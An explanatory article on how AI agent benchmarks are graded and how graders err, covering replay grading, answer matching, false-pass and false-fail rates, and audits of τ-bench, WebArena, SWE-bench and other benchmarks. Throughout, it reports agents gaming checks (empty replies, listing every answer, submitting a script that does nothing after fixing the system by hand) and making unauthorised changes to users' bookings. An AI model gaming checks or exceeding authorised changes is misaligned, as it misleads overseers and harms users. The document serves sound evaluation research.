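Code can also check the agent's tool calls. For Moreno's request, it might require the call cancel_booking(17) and forbid any call that changes another booking. Under the first rule, the agent that used the editing tool fails because it didn't make the required call, even though it left exactly the right table. The second rule fails the agent that moved Adeyemi's booking.

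Benchmark designers prefer to check outcomes mainly because an agent often finds a valid route that the designer did not think of, especially in a task with many steps. Pysklo and colleagues add that a sequence of calls that matches the expected one does not prove that the intended change took place. An agent may call the right tool with the right arguments and still get an error.

A reference sequence of calls can help explain why an agent failed. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, the grader checks the final state first, so an agent that succeeds by another route still passes. The analysis compares the agent's calls with the reference only when that check fails, to find which piece of information or which step was missing.

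But some requirements can't be checked from the final state. The airline's policy might require the agent to confirm a customer's identity before opening a booking, and the table would look the same whether or not it did. Reading Lind's private details wouldn't change the table either. An agent might also cancel booking 16 by mistake, restore it and then cancel booking 17. The final table would be correct, but Lind might already have received a cancellation email.

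*MobilePA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan tasks on phones, assigns each request a type of check before any model runs. If the solution requires a fixed sequence of operations, code checks the names, order and arguments of the tool calls and rejects extra calls with relevant side effects. If several routes could lead to the same result, code compares the change in the database with the expected change. For behaviour that neither method covers, such as asking a necessary question, the benchmark uses a rubric.

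A grader can find side effects in a transcript without requiring the agent to follow particular steps. SABench, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), contains 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. Its grader picks out every successful tool call that changed something, ignoring lookups and failed calls. It repeats the changes on a copy of the starting state and tests whether the user's goal is met. Separately, it compares each change with a list of what the user authorised. The agent that moved Adeyemi would get two results, goal achieved and unauthorised change, where most graders give one. The grader would also catch the agent that cancelled and restored Lind's booking, because the list does not permit any change to booking 16.

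On the 156 SABench tasks with a goal condition, 4.1% of the trials that met the goal also contained an unauthorised change. This is an estimate of what a check of the goal alone would miss, though SABench's designers built these tasks to tempt agents into overstepping. The share across all 2,211 trials of 11 models was 12.8%, but that overstates how often agents complete a task and damage something else, because it includes 45 ambiguous tasks in which the agent should ask a question before changing anything. Those tasks have no goal condition, so every trial counts as meeting the goal, even if the agent guessed.

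Checking for unauthorised changes also reveals differences between models that meet the goal about equally often. GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1% of trials and DeepSeek V3.2 in 87.6%, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of trials and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

People would disagree about which actions a request authorises. In one type of SABench task, the user asks the agent to move a meeting that includes people from outside the company. SABench counts sending them new invitations as unauthorised, but many users would be annoyed if the agent didn't send them. SABench describes its authorisation lists as an explicit default that others can inspect, and it also reports results under more permissive rules.

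### Replay grading

Sometimes the agent's job is to produce files that others can reuse. A working system at the end of the trial is poor evidence that the files work, because the agent may have fixed the system by hand. Suppose the airline wants a script that cancels booking 17. An agent cancels the booking directly in the live table and submits a script that does nothing. A check of the live table passes. In replay grading, the grader runs the script on a fresh copy of the table, finds booking 17 still confirmed, and fails the agent.

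*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses replay grading for 136 tasks in which an agent must deploy an application, which means building, connecting, running and monitoring its services. In one task, the customer wants an inventory service with a product database. The service must have an address that returns "ready" only while the database is reachable.

When the agent submits its work, the harness goes through four steps:

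1. It collects only the types of file that the task declares in advance, such as build instructions and monitoring settings.
2. It destroys the live environment.
3. It places the files in a clean copy of the project and deploys the application again.
4. It runs checks that the agent has never seen.

Ding and colleagues write the score as

s(w′) = Φ(C, Deploy_E(Π_g(w′), F)).

Here w′ is everything in the agent's workspace, and Π_g keeps only the declared files. F is the clean copy of the rest of the project. Deploy_E builds and starts the application in environment E, and Φ turns the results of the hidden checks C into a score. Only Π_g(w′) enters the formula, so nothing else in the workspace can affect the score. A service the agent started by hand adds nothing to the score, and the harness discards any edits to the application's source code. Agents learn from the task description that the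 grader will deploy their work afresh.

The checks form four layers, and each result is 0 or 1. The build layer b tests whether the application builds. The readiness layer r tests whether its services start and stay up. The behaviour layer e tests, among other things, whether they answer requests correctly and whether alarms go off when the grader causes a fault. The conformance layer c covers requirements such as the number of copies of each service and a ban on unencrypted passwords. The score is

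s = 0.25(b + br + bre + brc).

If the build fails, b is 0 and so is every term. An application that builds, stays up and meets the specification but gives wrong answers scores 0.25(1 + 1 + 0 + 1) = 0.75. A task counts as resolved only if the score is 1. The seven models in the experiment resolved between 52.9% and 75.0% of the tasks. Unresolved trials failed most often at the readiness layer (110 of 313). Readiness alone is weak evidence, because Ding and colleagues found that a health check that always reports "ready" can pass this layer. The behaviour layer therefore has to test what the service does.

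Hidden checks could unfairly favour the designer's own solution. Before releasing a task, Ding and colleagues confirm that their reference solution passes and that three trivial submissions fail: the unchanged workspace, a mechanical copy of the specification, and a minimal server that only answers on the right port. They also wrote a second, different solution for each of the 136 tasks and have records of it passing for 132, which is some evidence that the checks accept more than one approach.

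Replay takes longer than reading a database, and its verdicts are not strictly deterministic, because services may start in a different order or respond more slowly on another run. Ding and colleagues reduce this problem by checking conditions over a period instead of at one moment, for example that a service does not restart for a while. They fix the versions of the base software, but the grader can still download other packages while it rebuilds the application, and those packages may change.

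## How is a written answer compared with a stored reference answer?

Many tasks leave nothing in a database to check. If a shop manager asks an agent how much the shop refunded in March, the grader has to compare the agent's text with a reference answer. If the reference answer is "1200 USD" and the agent writes "$1,200.00", the manager would accept it, but a grader might mark it wrong, depending on how it compares the two.

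### From exact match to typed fields

Exact match is the strictest method. It passes an answer only if every character matches the reference answer, so "$1,200.00" fails if the reference is "1200".

Normalisation rewrites both texts in a standard form before comparing them. Code might convert letters to lower case, remove commas from numbers, drop trailing zeros after the decimal point, and replace a dollar sign with "usd" after the number. "$1,200.00" then becomes "1200 usd", and the answer passes if the two normalised texts match. A rule that deletes all punctuation would instead produce "120000", a different amount. Code can also sort lists before comparing them, which works for "Which customers asked for a refund?" but not for "Rank our three best-selling products", where the order matters.

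Substring match accepts any answer that contains the reference answer. This helps when agents reply in full sentences, but it rejects "$1,200.00" if the reference is "1200 USD". Shortening the reference to "1200" would still reject "$1,200.00" because of the comma, and it would also accept "12000".

With a numeric tolerance, code extracts the number x from the answer and accepts it if it is close enough to the reference. For a reference of 1200 and a tolerance of 1%, the condition is |x − 1200| ≤ 12, which "$1,200.00" meets. A tolerance suits measurements and estimates better than accounting, where a difference of 12 dollars is an error.

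Typed comparison treats each part of an answer as a particular kind of data, such as a date or a sum of money, with its own rules. The answer's notation can differ from the reference's, but the content must match. For example, if code reads both as an amount of 1200 and the currency USD, the answer passes.

The table applies all five methods to six answers. The tolerance check reads only the first number in the text.

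| Answer | Correct? | Exact | Normalised | Substring | Within 1% | Typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200.00 | Yes | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| USD 1,200 | Yes | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The refunds came to 1200 USD | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| It was not 1200 USD | No | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 900 USD or 1200 USD | No | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
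| 1200 EUR | No | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Typed comparison's only mistake here is rejecting the full sentence. It accepts only a sum of money, so the agent has to know the required format.

### Rewording, hedging and guessing

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed failed trials on 165 WebArena tasks by hand. The correct answers that the grader had rejected included answers in an equivalent format, answers with harmless extra text, and lists in a different order when the task had not specified one.

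Sometimes a correct answer doesn't match the reference because the task didn't specify how to write it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) lists details that a task may leave open, including rounding, date formats, and whether to give a percentage or a decimal. If the reference answer is 0.12 and the task doesn't specify a form, an agent that answers "12%" is also correct.

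Substring matching tends instead to accept wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues warn that it can accept a negated answer or one that lists every possibility. For example, an agent that doesn't know which of five warehouses holds an item can pass by naming all five. *LoWAgent* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for web agents, stores wrong answers as well as right ones. An answer passes only if it contains an expected value and none of the stored wrong answers. This works as long as the designer has anticipated the wrong answers agents will give.

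Listing several answers is sometimes helpful rather than a trick, though. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) tests agents that investigate cyberattacks, and some agents gave two IP addresses when only one was correct. The security experts consulted for the benchmark still found such an answer helpful, because it narrowed the search to two addresses.

An agent can also pass by guessing. If a question has m equally likely answers, a random guess is right with probability 1/m. This is 1/2 for a yes-or-no question and 1/12, or about 8%, for "Which month had the most refunds?" An agent that can work out a share p of the answers and guesses the rest has an expected score of

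p + (1 − p)/m.

If an agent knows the answer with probability p = 0.4 and otherwise guesses at random, its expected score is 0.70 on yes-or-no questions but only 0.45 on questions whose answer is a month. If the grader uses substring matching, the agent can improve its odds by naming several answers, since a guess that names g of the m possible answers is marked correct with probability g/m.

### GAIA's short answers

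One way to avoid these problems is to write questions that suit the grader. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has 466 questions for general-purpose assistants, each with a single short answer, which is a number, a few words or a comma-separated list. Finding the answer can take many steps, such as searching the web, reading a spreadsheet or examining a picture.

One of the easier questions asks how many people enrolled in a clinical trial, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health. The answer is 90. A harder one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent must identify the one who appears smaller, find the NASA astronaut group that person belonged to, and name the member who spent the least time in space, giving that time in minutes. The answer is "White; 5876", which an agent is unlikely to guess.

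A standard prompt tells agents to finish with the words "FINAL ANSWER" followed by the answer. Unless the question says otherwise, numbers should have no commas or units, and text should have no articles or abbreviations. The grader then applies what Mialon and colleagues call a quasi exact match, with normalisation that depends on the type of the reference answer. Some normalisation is clearly necessary, because the astronaut question requires a comma in the number of minutes but the reference answer printed in the paper doesn't have one.

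Most of the work went into making sure that each question had only one correct answer. Two more people answered every question independently, and a question was ready to use only if both agreed with its writer. This was true of 68% of the questions, and Mialon and colleagues corrected or removed the rest. Faulty questions typically relied on a web page without saying which version. Writing and checking a question took about two hours.

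This design excludes a lot of what people want from an assistant. GAIA has no tasks that involve booking a meeting or posting a comment, and it doesn't grade how the agent reached its answer. Mialon and colleagues also point out that a real user would ask a vaguer question than GAIA does, and that a useful assistant would then cite its sources or choose the most trustworthy one. They left this kind of response out because it is hard to grade.

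### Short answers matched by a model

Some papers report GAIA scores without using GAIA's original matching code. *DAGent* (2026) replaces it with a model prompted to judge whether two answers are equivalent, for consistency with its other benchmarks. *ToolAnchor* (2026) also uses a model, with a prompt it describes as GAIA's official one. A model may accept a paraphrase that the code would reject, so GAIA scores are comparable only if the same grader produced them.

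In the prompt that *ToolAnchor* reproduces for BrowseComp, again as the official one, a model extracts the final answer from the agent's response and decides whether it matches the reference, allowing a small margin of error for numbers. It is told not to try to solve the problem itself. Code would also seem suitable for grading BrowseComp, the set of research questions on which *BrowseComp-Plus* draws. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), its 1,266 questions are hard to solve but have short answers that are easy to verify.

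Comparing two short phrases is much easier than judging a whole transcript. *ContextBudget* (2026) reports a difference of less than 1% between two judges that used the same prompt on BrowseComp-Plus. This is good evidence that the judges are consistent, although both can make the same mistake.

Code can also handle the easy cases and leave the rest to a model. For its search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) first checks whether the answer exactly matches the reference. A match passes without review by a model, which is reasonable because exact matches are rarely wrong. Otherwise, a model checks whether the agent gave the right answer in different words.

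### How WebArena checked its tasks

WebArena, the benchmark with websites in containers, has tasks that ask for information and tasks that ask the agent to go somewhere or change something. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, therefore combined several checks:

| Task | Original check |
|---|---|
| Name the customer with the most cancellations | The answer is exactly "Samantha Jones" |
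| Find the name and email for a phone number | The answer contains "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" |
| Compare walking and driving times | A model finds the answer equivalent to "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min" |
| Open the merge requests assigned to me | The browser's final address matches the stored one |
| Ask on a forum whether I need a car in New York | The latest post is in the "nyc" forum and contains "a car in NYC" |

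For the forum task, code finds the address of the latest post, opens the page and reads the text. This check would also pass a post that said "I sold a car in NYC".

The model-based check, called fuzzy_match, is for answers that can take many forms, such as "2h58min" and "2 hour 58 minutes". Zhou and colleagues used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of more tedious tasks that adopts WebArena's checks, uses GPT-4o instead. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports WebArena results based on a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. Two teams could therefore run the same WebArena tasks with different graders.

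### What WebArena Verified changed

*WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) keeps WebArena's websites but removes the model judge and replaces substring matching with typed comparison. It also audits all 812 tasks, corrects faulty checks and clarifies ambiguous instructions.

Agents now have to reply in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of data. The reply states whether the agent retrieved information, navigated to a page or changed something, along with a status, such as SUCCESS, and any data the agent found. *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, ServiceNow's guide to the benchmark, gives the example of a task asking for monthly order counts from January to May 2023. The agent abbreviates some months ("Jan", "Feb") and spells out others ("March", "April"). The grader converts them all to full names in lower case, turns the counts into numbers, and finds that they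 match the reference. The result file shows the values before and after conversion, so a developer can see whether the conversion caused an error.

Typed comparison works only if the agent knows which fields to fill in. One of the original tasks asked for the "full address" of every US international airport within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls. Agents interpreted this differently, and one replied with a long sentence containing the street, town and county of Buffalo's airport. The revised task, described in ServiceNow's *v1.0.0*, asks for the airport's name, state and zip code. The old reply would still fail, but now because it gives only one of the two airports in the sample answer. The revised task is also a little easier because agents no longer have to find the street.

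For navigation and changes, the grader reads a log of the browser's requests to the website and the responses it received, as ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* describes. If the task is to open a sales report for February 2023, code checks that the browser requested the report page with the right start and end dates and that the server responded with a success code. The code can ignore details that change every time, such as a session number. Because the log is a file, anyone can regrade an old trial without running the websites. A new page layout broke checks in OSWorld but wouldn't break these, although a new address could.

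The log is less direct evidence than the database. A success code shows that the server accepted a request but doesn't show what it stored. For some tasks, any matching request is enough, so an agent could make the right change, undo it and still pass unless there is another check. The log also can't show what text appeared on the page.

This kind of check also only works if the agent uses a browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tests a system called Baya that can send commands directly to a site's programming interface, which leaves no browser log to check. For 581 of the tasks, the paper therefore combines the revised instructions with WebArena's older checks of answers and page contents.

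The paper's abstract reports that the new grading reduced false fails by "approximately 11%" for the one agent it was tested on, but doesn't specify whether this is a relative reduction or percentage points. If the old grader had wrongly failed 20% of successful trials, an 11% relative reduction would lower that to 17.8%, while an 11-point reduction would lower it to 9%. The abstract gives no figure for false passes.

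The benchmark has also changed since the abstract, which describes a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks. That subset has 258 tasks in the downloadable package, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026). Each result file records hashes of the tasks and the grading software so that readers can tell which version produced a score.

### Does a required format test the wrong skill?

An agent that finds the right answer but presents it in the wrong format fails. One objection is that the benchmark measures how well agents follow formatting rules as well as how well they do the task. *ExCyTIn-Bench* gives this as its reason for using a model judge. Its agents would write "The final answer is" before an IP address, or give a user's email address when the reference answer was only the user name. The paper describes strict formatting as a secondary ability that the benchmark was not meant to measure.

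Zhu and colleagues disagree, arguing that users often specify a format and that an agent that ignores it has really failed. This seems right if another program will read the answer, but too harsh if a person will.

ServiceNow replies that modern models rarely have trouble producing valid JSON, which is plausible, but valid JSON can still contain the wrong label. For example, an agent fails a navigation task if it opens the right page but reports that it "retrieved" something. Agents built on recent models also still make mistakes with other formats. Gan and colleagues examined 102 failed trials of GPT-5.5 and attributed nine mainly to browser commands in an invalid format. In another case, the agent worked out a driving time correctly but then ended the trial with invalid commands, and the harness recorded an error.

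### Tasks with no valid answer

Some tasks are deliberately impossible, to test whether an agent will say so or make up an answer. In one WebArena task, the agent has to find the contact number of the benchmark's online shop, which the site doesn't provide. The reference answer is "N/A", and the agent should reply with something equivalent.

Zhou and colleagues at first told agents to stop if they believed a task was impossible. GPT-4 then gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. Removing this instruction lowered GPT-4's success rate on the impossible tasks from 77.78% to 44.44%, but raised it on the possible ones from 8.63% to 13.02%. Its overall score rose from 11.70% to 14.41% because few tasks are impossible (the rates imply 36 of 812).

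An agent that gave up on every task would pass all 36 and score 4.4%. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's model judge accepted an empty reply to these tasks, so the agent wouldn't have to say "N/A".

In WebArena Verified, an agent that reports a task as unachievable must also give a reason. ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* lists five error codes, including NOT_FOUND_ERROR for missing information and PERMISSION_DENIED_ERROR for something the user is not allowed to do. An agent that gives up and picks a code at random has a one-in-five chance of being right. The agent can add an explanation, but the grader ignores it. This could be unfair to an agent that correctly refuses a task but picks a similar code, for example when a button is missing because the user lacks permission.

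The designer can also be wrong about what is impossible. XLANG Lab had marked an OSWorld task about customising the background of the code editor VS Code as infeasible because the built-in options were not enough. Some models found a way to do it by installing an extension. The original check passed an agent only if it declared the task impossible, so an agent that did what the user asked failed.

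## How often is the code's verdict wrong, and how are checks tested?

A deterministic grader that misjudges a piece of work will misjudge it again every time. The effect on a score depends on three rates. Let p be the share of trials in which the agent really does the task. Let a be the false-pass rate, the share of unsuccessful trials that the grader passes, and b the false-fail rate, the share of successful trials that it fails. Then

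observed success rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

With p = 0.60, a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, the observed rate is 0.54 + 0.02 = 0.56. The grader gets 8% of verdicts wrong, but the score is only four percentage points too low because the two kinds of error partly cancel.

Errors do more harm when they affect one agent more than another:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate p | 0.70 | 0.65 |
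| False-fail rate b | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| False-pass rate a | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Observed rate | 0.575 | 0.635 |

Agent A is better but scores six points lower. This could happen if A often solves tasks in ways the designer didn't expect, or writes its answers in a form the grader rejects.

Running more trials doesn't fix this, because it brings A's score closer to 0.575 when the true rate is 0.70. The errors also tend to be concentrated in particular tasks. If 10% of tasks have a wrong reference answer and their checks reject all correct work, a perfect agent will fail those tasks in every round.

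### Ten benchmarks and a checklist

In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues assessed ten widely used benchmarks against their Agentic Benchmark Checklist and ran experiments to measure the effect of the flaws they found. Under the checklist, a benchmark has task validity if an agent can succeed at a task exactly when it has the ability the benchmark claims to measure. It has outcome validity if the grader passes exactly those trials in which the agent did the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

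τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct final database is then the same as the starting one. An agent that returned nothing at all passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. Another trivial agent, which put the whole database into its reply, scored 40% and 9.6%, because a few tasks only search the reply for a piece of text. The database comparison was right that nothing should change. But a customer who got no reply would hardly say that the agent had handled the request.

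Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites, overstates their performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. Code caused only some of this error, through text matching that ignored irrelevant extra content. The benchmark's model judge also contributed by accepting empty replies.

The error was much larger in KernelBench, where agents write programs for graphics chips. The grader ran the agent's program and a reference program on random numbers and compared the results. This comparison can't catch mistakes in some tasks. For example, one task computes the average of n numbers that always add up to 1, so the answer is 1/n whatever the input. The grader also never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues had a model, o3-mini, look for flaws in a sample of programs and write new tests, which they checked by hand and ran on a large set of programs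 from earlier work. The original grader had overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

CVE-Bench, a security benchmark built by some of the same researchers, had a similar weakness. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and learns from the delay whether a guess about its contents was right. To detect this, the grader looked for the word SLEEP in the database log, but the word appears there even if the SLEEP command never runs. This overstated performance by 32.5%.

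SWE-bench's tests can also miss mistakes. In one task, seaborn, a Python charting library, mishandled missing values when fitting a curve. An incorrect patch deleted missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. It passed because the test removes x and y values from the same rows, so the lengths always matched. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found wrong patches passing on about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Correcting those verdicts would change 24% of the top 50 positions on the leaderboard.

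### Repairs since the checklist

Most of these findings describe versions that have since changed. WebArena Verified replaced the model judge and the substring matching. Sierra, which develops τ-bench, added many fixes from users to the airline, retail and telecom tasks in a release that Barres dates to 18 March 2026. Princeton University's public comparison of agents lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictions with the airline's policy (*Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*). Its main results now come from a cleaned subset (*Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*).

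Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated τ-bench into Japanese in *J-tau* and found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks in the English original were still invalid. In some of these, the customer has several payment cards and the instructions don't say which one to use, so the agent passes only if it happens to choose the card in the reference solution. With three cards, even a perfect agent would have to guess, and would fail two times out of three.

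Yano and colleagues also found a fault in how τ-bench adds up the verdicts. It treats an empty reply as a technical problem, retries up to three times, and then leaves the trial out of the score, so an agent that returns nothing no longer passes but doesn't fail either. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended 75 of its 150 airline trials with an empty reply and still scored 93.3%, above GPT-5.6 Sol's 85.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted empty and malformed replies as failures, the small model's score fell to 28.7%. The strongest models' scores changed little, because they rarely send empty replies.

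### Correcting a score for known errors

If a and b are known, anyone can solve the formula for the true success rate:

p = (observed rate − a) / (1 − a − b).

Most audits count faulty tasks or wrong reference answers rather than reporting these rates. Estimating the share of wrong verdicts from those counts requires further assumptions.

On BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, the same rate of incorrect reference queries can lower or raise a system's corrected score, depending on how those errors are assumed to affect grading. Zhu and colleagues used another group's review of 500 tasks, which found 11.65% of the reference queries incorrect. They assumed that 11.65% of the passes and 11.65% of the fails were wrong, which lowers the top system's score from 74.9% to 69.1%. Once they allow for chance, that system could rank anywhere from first to thirteenth.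 If the grader instead fails 11.65% of correct queries and passes 11.65% of incorrect ones (a = b = 0.1165), the formula above raises the score to 82.5%.

Raising it seems more plausible to me than lowering it would be to a reader of the leaderboard, but neither assumption is good.

A wrong reference query will usually make the grader reject correct answers. It will rarely make the grader accept an incorrect one, because the model would have to make the same mistake as the person who wrote the reference. So the false rejection rate b is probably much larger than the false acceptance rate a.

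The number of wrong references found depends on who reviews them. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) describes a stricter review of 100 randomly chosen BIRD tasks that corrected 48 of them, including the reference query in 41. Some of the wrong queries gave the same result as the corrected ones on the available data, so those mistakes did not affect the verdict.

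### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 that looked sound. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review, which covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

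In 49 of these tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the description. The description of a task from the mathematics library SymPy covers one bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

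The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible and the rest were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. But the audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, which is where false fails are concentrated. It would have missed an easy task whose tests accept wrong patches, so it can't be used to estimate a.

Some models can pass even the faulty tasks because their training data included the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't specify, and the model's reasoning referred to the software release that introduced it. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for at least some tasks. A model that has memorized the fix can use the names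 the tests require, so its false-fail rate is lower than that of an equally skilled model that was never trained on it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decisions and labelled 200 as broken. A separate review, in which five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks, labelled 249 as broken.

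Agents can pass some broken tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that passed only the others would score at most 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests probably account for some of these passes. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' main complaint was that an incomplete fix could pass.

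*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) found errors in human reviewers' earlier labels for benchmarks of this type. Reviewers had marked descriptions as clear even though key information was behind a web link the model couldn't open, and tests as adequate even though they required an exact error message the description didn't give. OpenAI now recommends neither version of SWE-bench and has asked for new benchmarks written for the purpose by experienced developers.

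### Full marks for invented data

The faults in SWE-bench affect only some tasks, but a grader can also check the wrong thing in every task. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, which imitates the collection of trade statistics. The agent downloads records page by page from an unreliable mock service, removes duplicates and subtotals, and submits the result with a log and a summary of the data.

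The original grader was a deterministic rubric of 100 points. For correctness, it compared the number of records with the number that the agent's own summary gave. It never compared the records with the true ones. Zhang and colleagues tested it with three prepared submissions:

| Submission | Rubric score | Score against the true records |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records | 0.987 | 1 |
| Invented records with a matching summary | 0.987 | 0 |
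| No records, but a tidy summary and log | 0.648 | 0 |

Correct records with a contradictory summary lost 0.398 points, which would put them below the empty submission.

The last column uses the F1 score, which combines the share of submitted records that are correct (precision) with the share of correct records that the agent submitted (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

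A program generates ComtradeBench's records from a fixed seed, so the true records are always available and this better check costs nothing extra.

The models still scored about the same after the rubric was replaced, because the scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results for all of them. A script with no language model scored 96.8, against 97.5 for Kimi and Claude. The scores differed only when Zhang and colleagues both compared the records with the truth and made the models handle retries, duplicates and submission themselves. Claude Fable 5 then scored 0.974, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0. Those zeros are hard to interpret, because a weak model may handle the faults correctly but fail to write out the long list of records.

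### Better agents and unexpected solutions

False fails can become more common as agents improve. In the τ²-bench booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed by finding a loophole, a weaker agent might have missed the loophole, followed the expected route and passed. If this happens often, the better agent has the higher b, as Agent A does in the example above.

Anthropic describes a larger effect on CORE-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. The grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks had random results that couldn't be reproduced exactly. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed these problems and switched to a less restrictive scaffold. Anthropic doesn't report the effects of the fixes and the new scaffold separately, so it's unknown how much of the 53-point gain came from correcting the grader.

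The same guide mentions tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the instructions set a target score but the grader required agents to exceed it. The grader wrongly failed models that followed the instructions and stopped at the target, while models that ignored the target did better.

### Testing a check before release

Designers can look for both kinds of error before any agent attempts the benchmark by grading work they already know to be correct or wrong. If all the submissions are correct, p = 1 and the observed rate is 1 − b, and if all are wrong, p = 0 and the observed rate is a. These error rates are for the prepared submissions and may differ for an agent's work.

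The simplest correct submission is the reference solution. If it fails, the task, the environment or the grader is faulty. *Veritas* (2026), which tests the official checks of several benchmarks, ran the reference solutions for 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In the *Veritas* environment, 22 solutions failed their own tasks' tests, ten produced no verdict, and one task's environment could not be built. A benchmark that worked for its designers may need checking again on another team's machines. If the reference solution passes, that shows only that the grader accepts one correct solution, so Ding and colleagues wrote a second, different solution for every task in FDE-Bench. A second solution to the pylint task would probably have exposed the hidden function name.

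The simplest wrong submission for testing a check is to do no work. In *Veritas*, doing nothing failed all 72 tasks that remained from Terminal-Bench and a related science benchmark. The same test on τ-bench's airline tasks would have immediately shown that doing nothing passes 38% of them.

Agents usually fail in less obvious ways, so designers also make copies of the reference solution with one deliberate mistake each, which software engineers call mutants. If a mutant passes, either the tests have a gap or the change made no real difference. *Veritas* reports that Terminal-Bench's official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered versions of its reference solutions. Fifteen of those 44 had exactly the same effect as the reference, so accepting them was correct. The other 29 are possible false passes. Mutants can't reveal false fails, because none is supposed to pass.

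Someone should inspect the tasks that no agent passed. According to Anthropic, a task that a leading model fails in all of 100 trials is usually broken. Anthropic also recommends reading transcripts to see whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. Terminal-Bench's notes on version 2.1 (2026) describe changes to 28 tasks, several of which no agent had solved. The largest gains came on tasks that had gone out of date, lacked computing resources or had faulty instructions. After the changes, no task remained unsolved.

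### GameEngineBench as a worked case

*GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) used all of these methods. It has 110 programming tasks from nine projects built with Unreal Engine, software for making video games. The researchers removed a working feature from each project and described what it should do. The agent has to rebuild the feature, and the grader then adds hidden tests and runs the game.

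For each task, La and colleagues first confirmed that the reference solution passed and that the project without the feature failed for the intended reason. They had one model attempt the task and another review the result for overly strict tests or incomplete instructions. Two game developers then reviewed every task. After preliminary runs with eleven agents, they revised some tests and instructions again, froze them, and reran all eleven agents from scratch, so no graded submission had influenced the tests.

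The frozen tests passed every reference solution in two rounds, 220 out of 220, although one test that is sensitive to a busy machine needed a second attempt. La and colleagues also regraded all 1,210 agent submissions on fresh machines. Ten of 11,307 test results changed, but no verdict did. Regrading can't show that the verdicts are correct, but this consistency is a good result for a game engine, where events can happen in a slightly different order on each run. The tests therefore wait for a condition to become true within a time limit.

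Part of the evidence on correctness comes from 567 mutants covering 72 of the tasks. The tests rejected 550 of the mutants, or 97.0%. La and colleagues call this rate an upper bound because they had used the same mutants to find and repair weak tests. They also explain why each of the other 17 passed. In one, computer-controlled players stop arriving after the first wave. The test misses this because it checks that the timer for new players is running when the match starts but never waits for the second wave.

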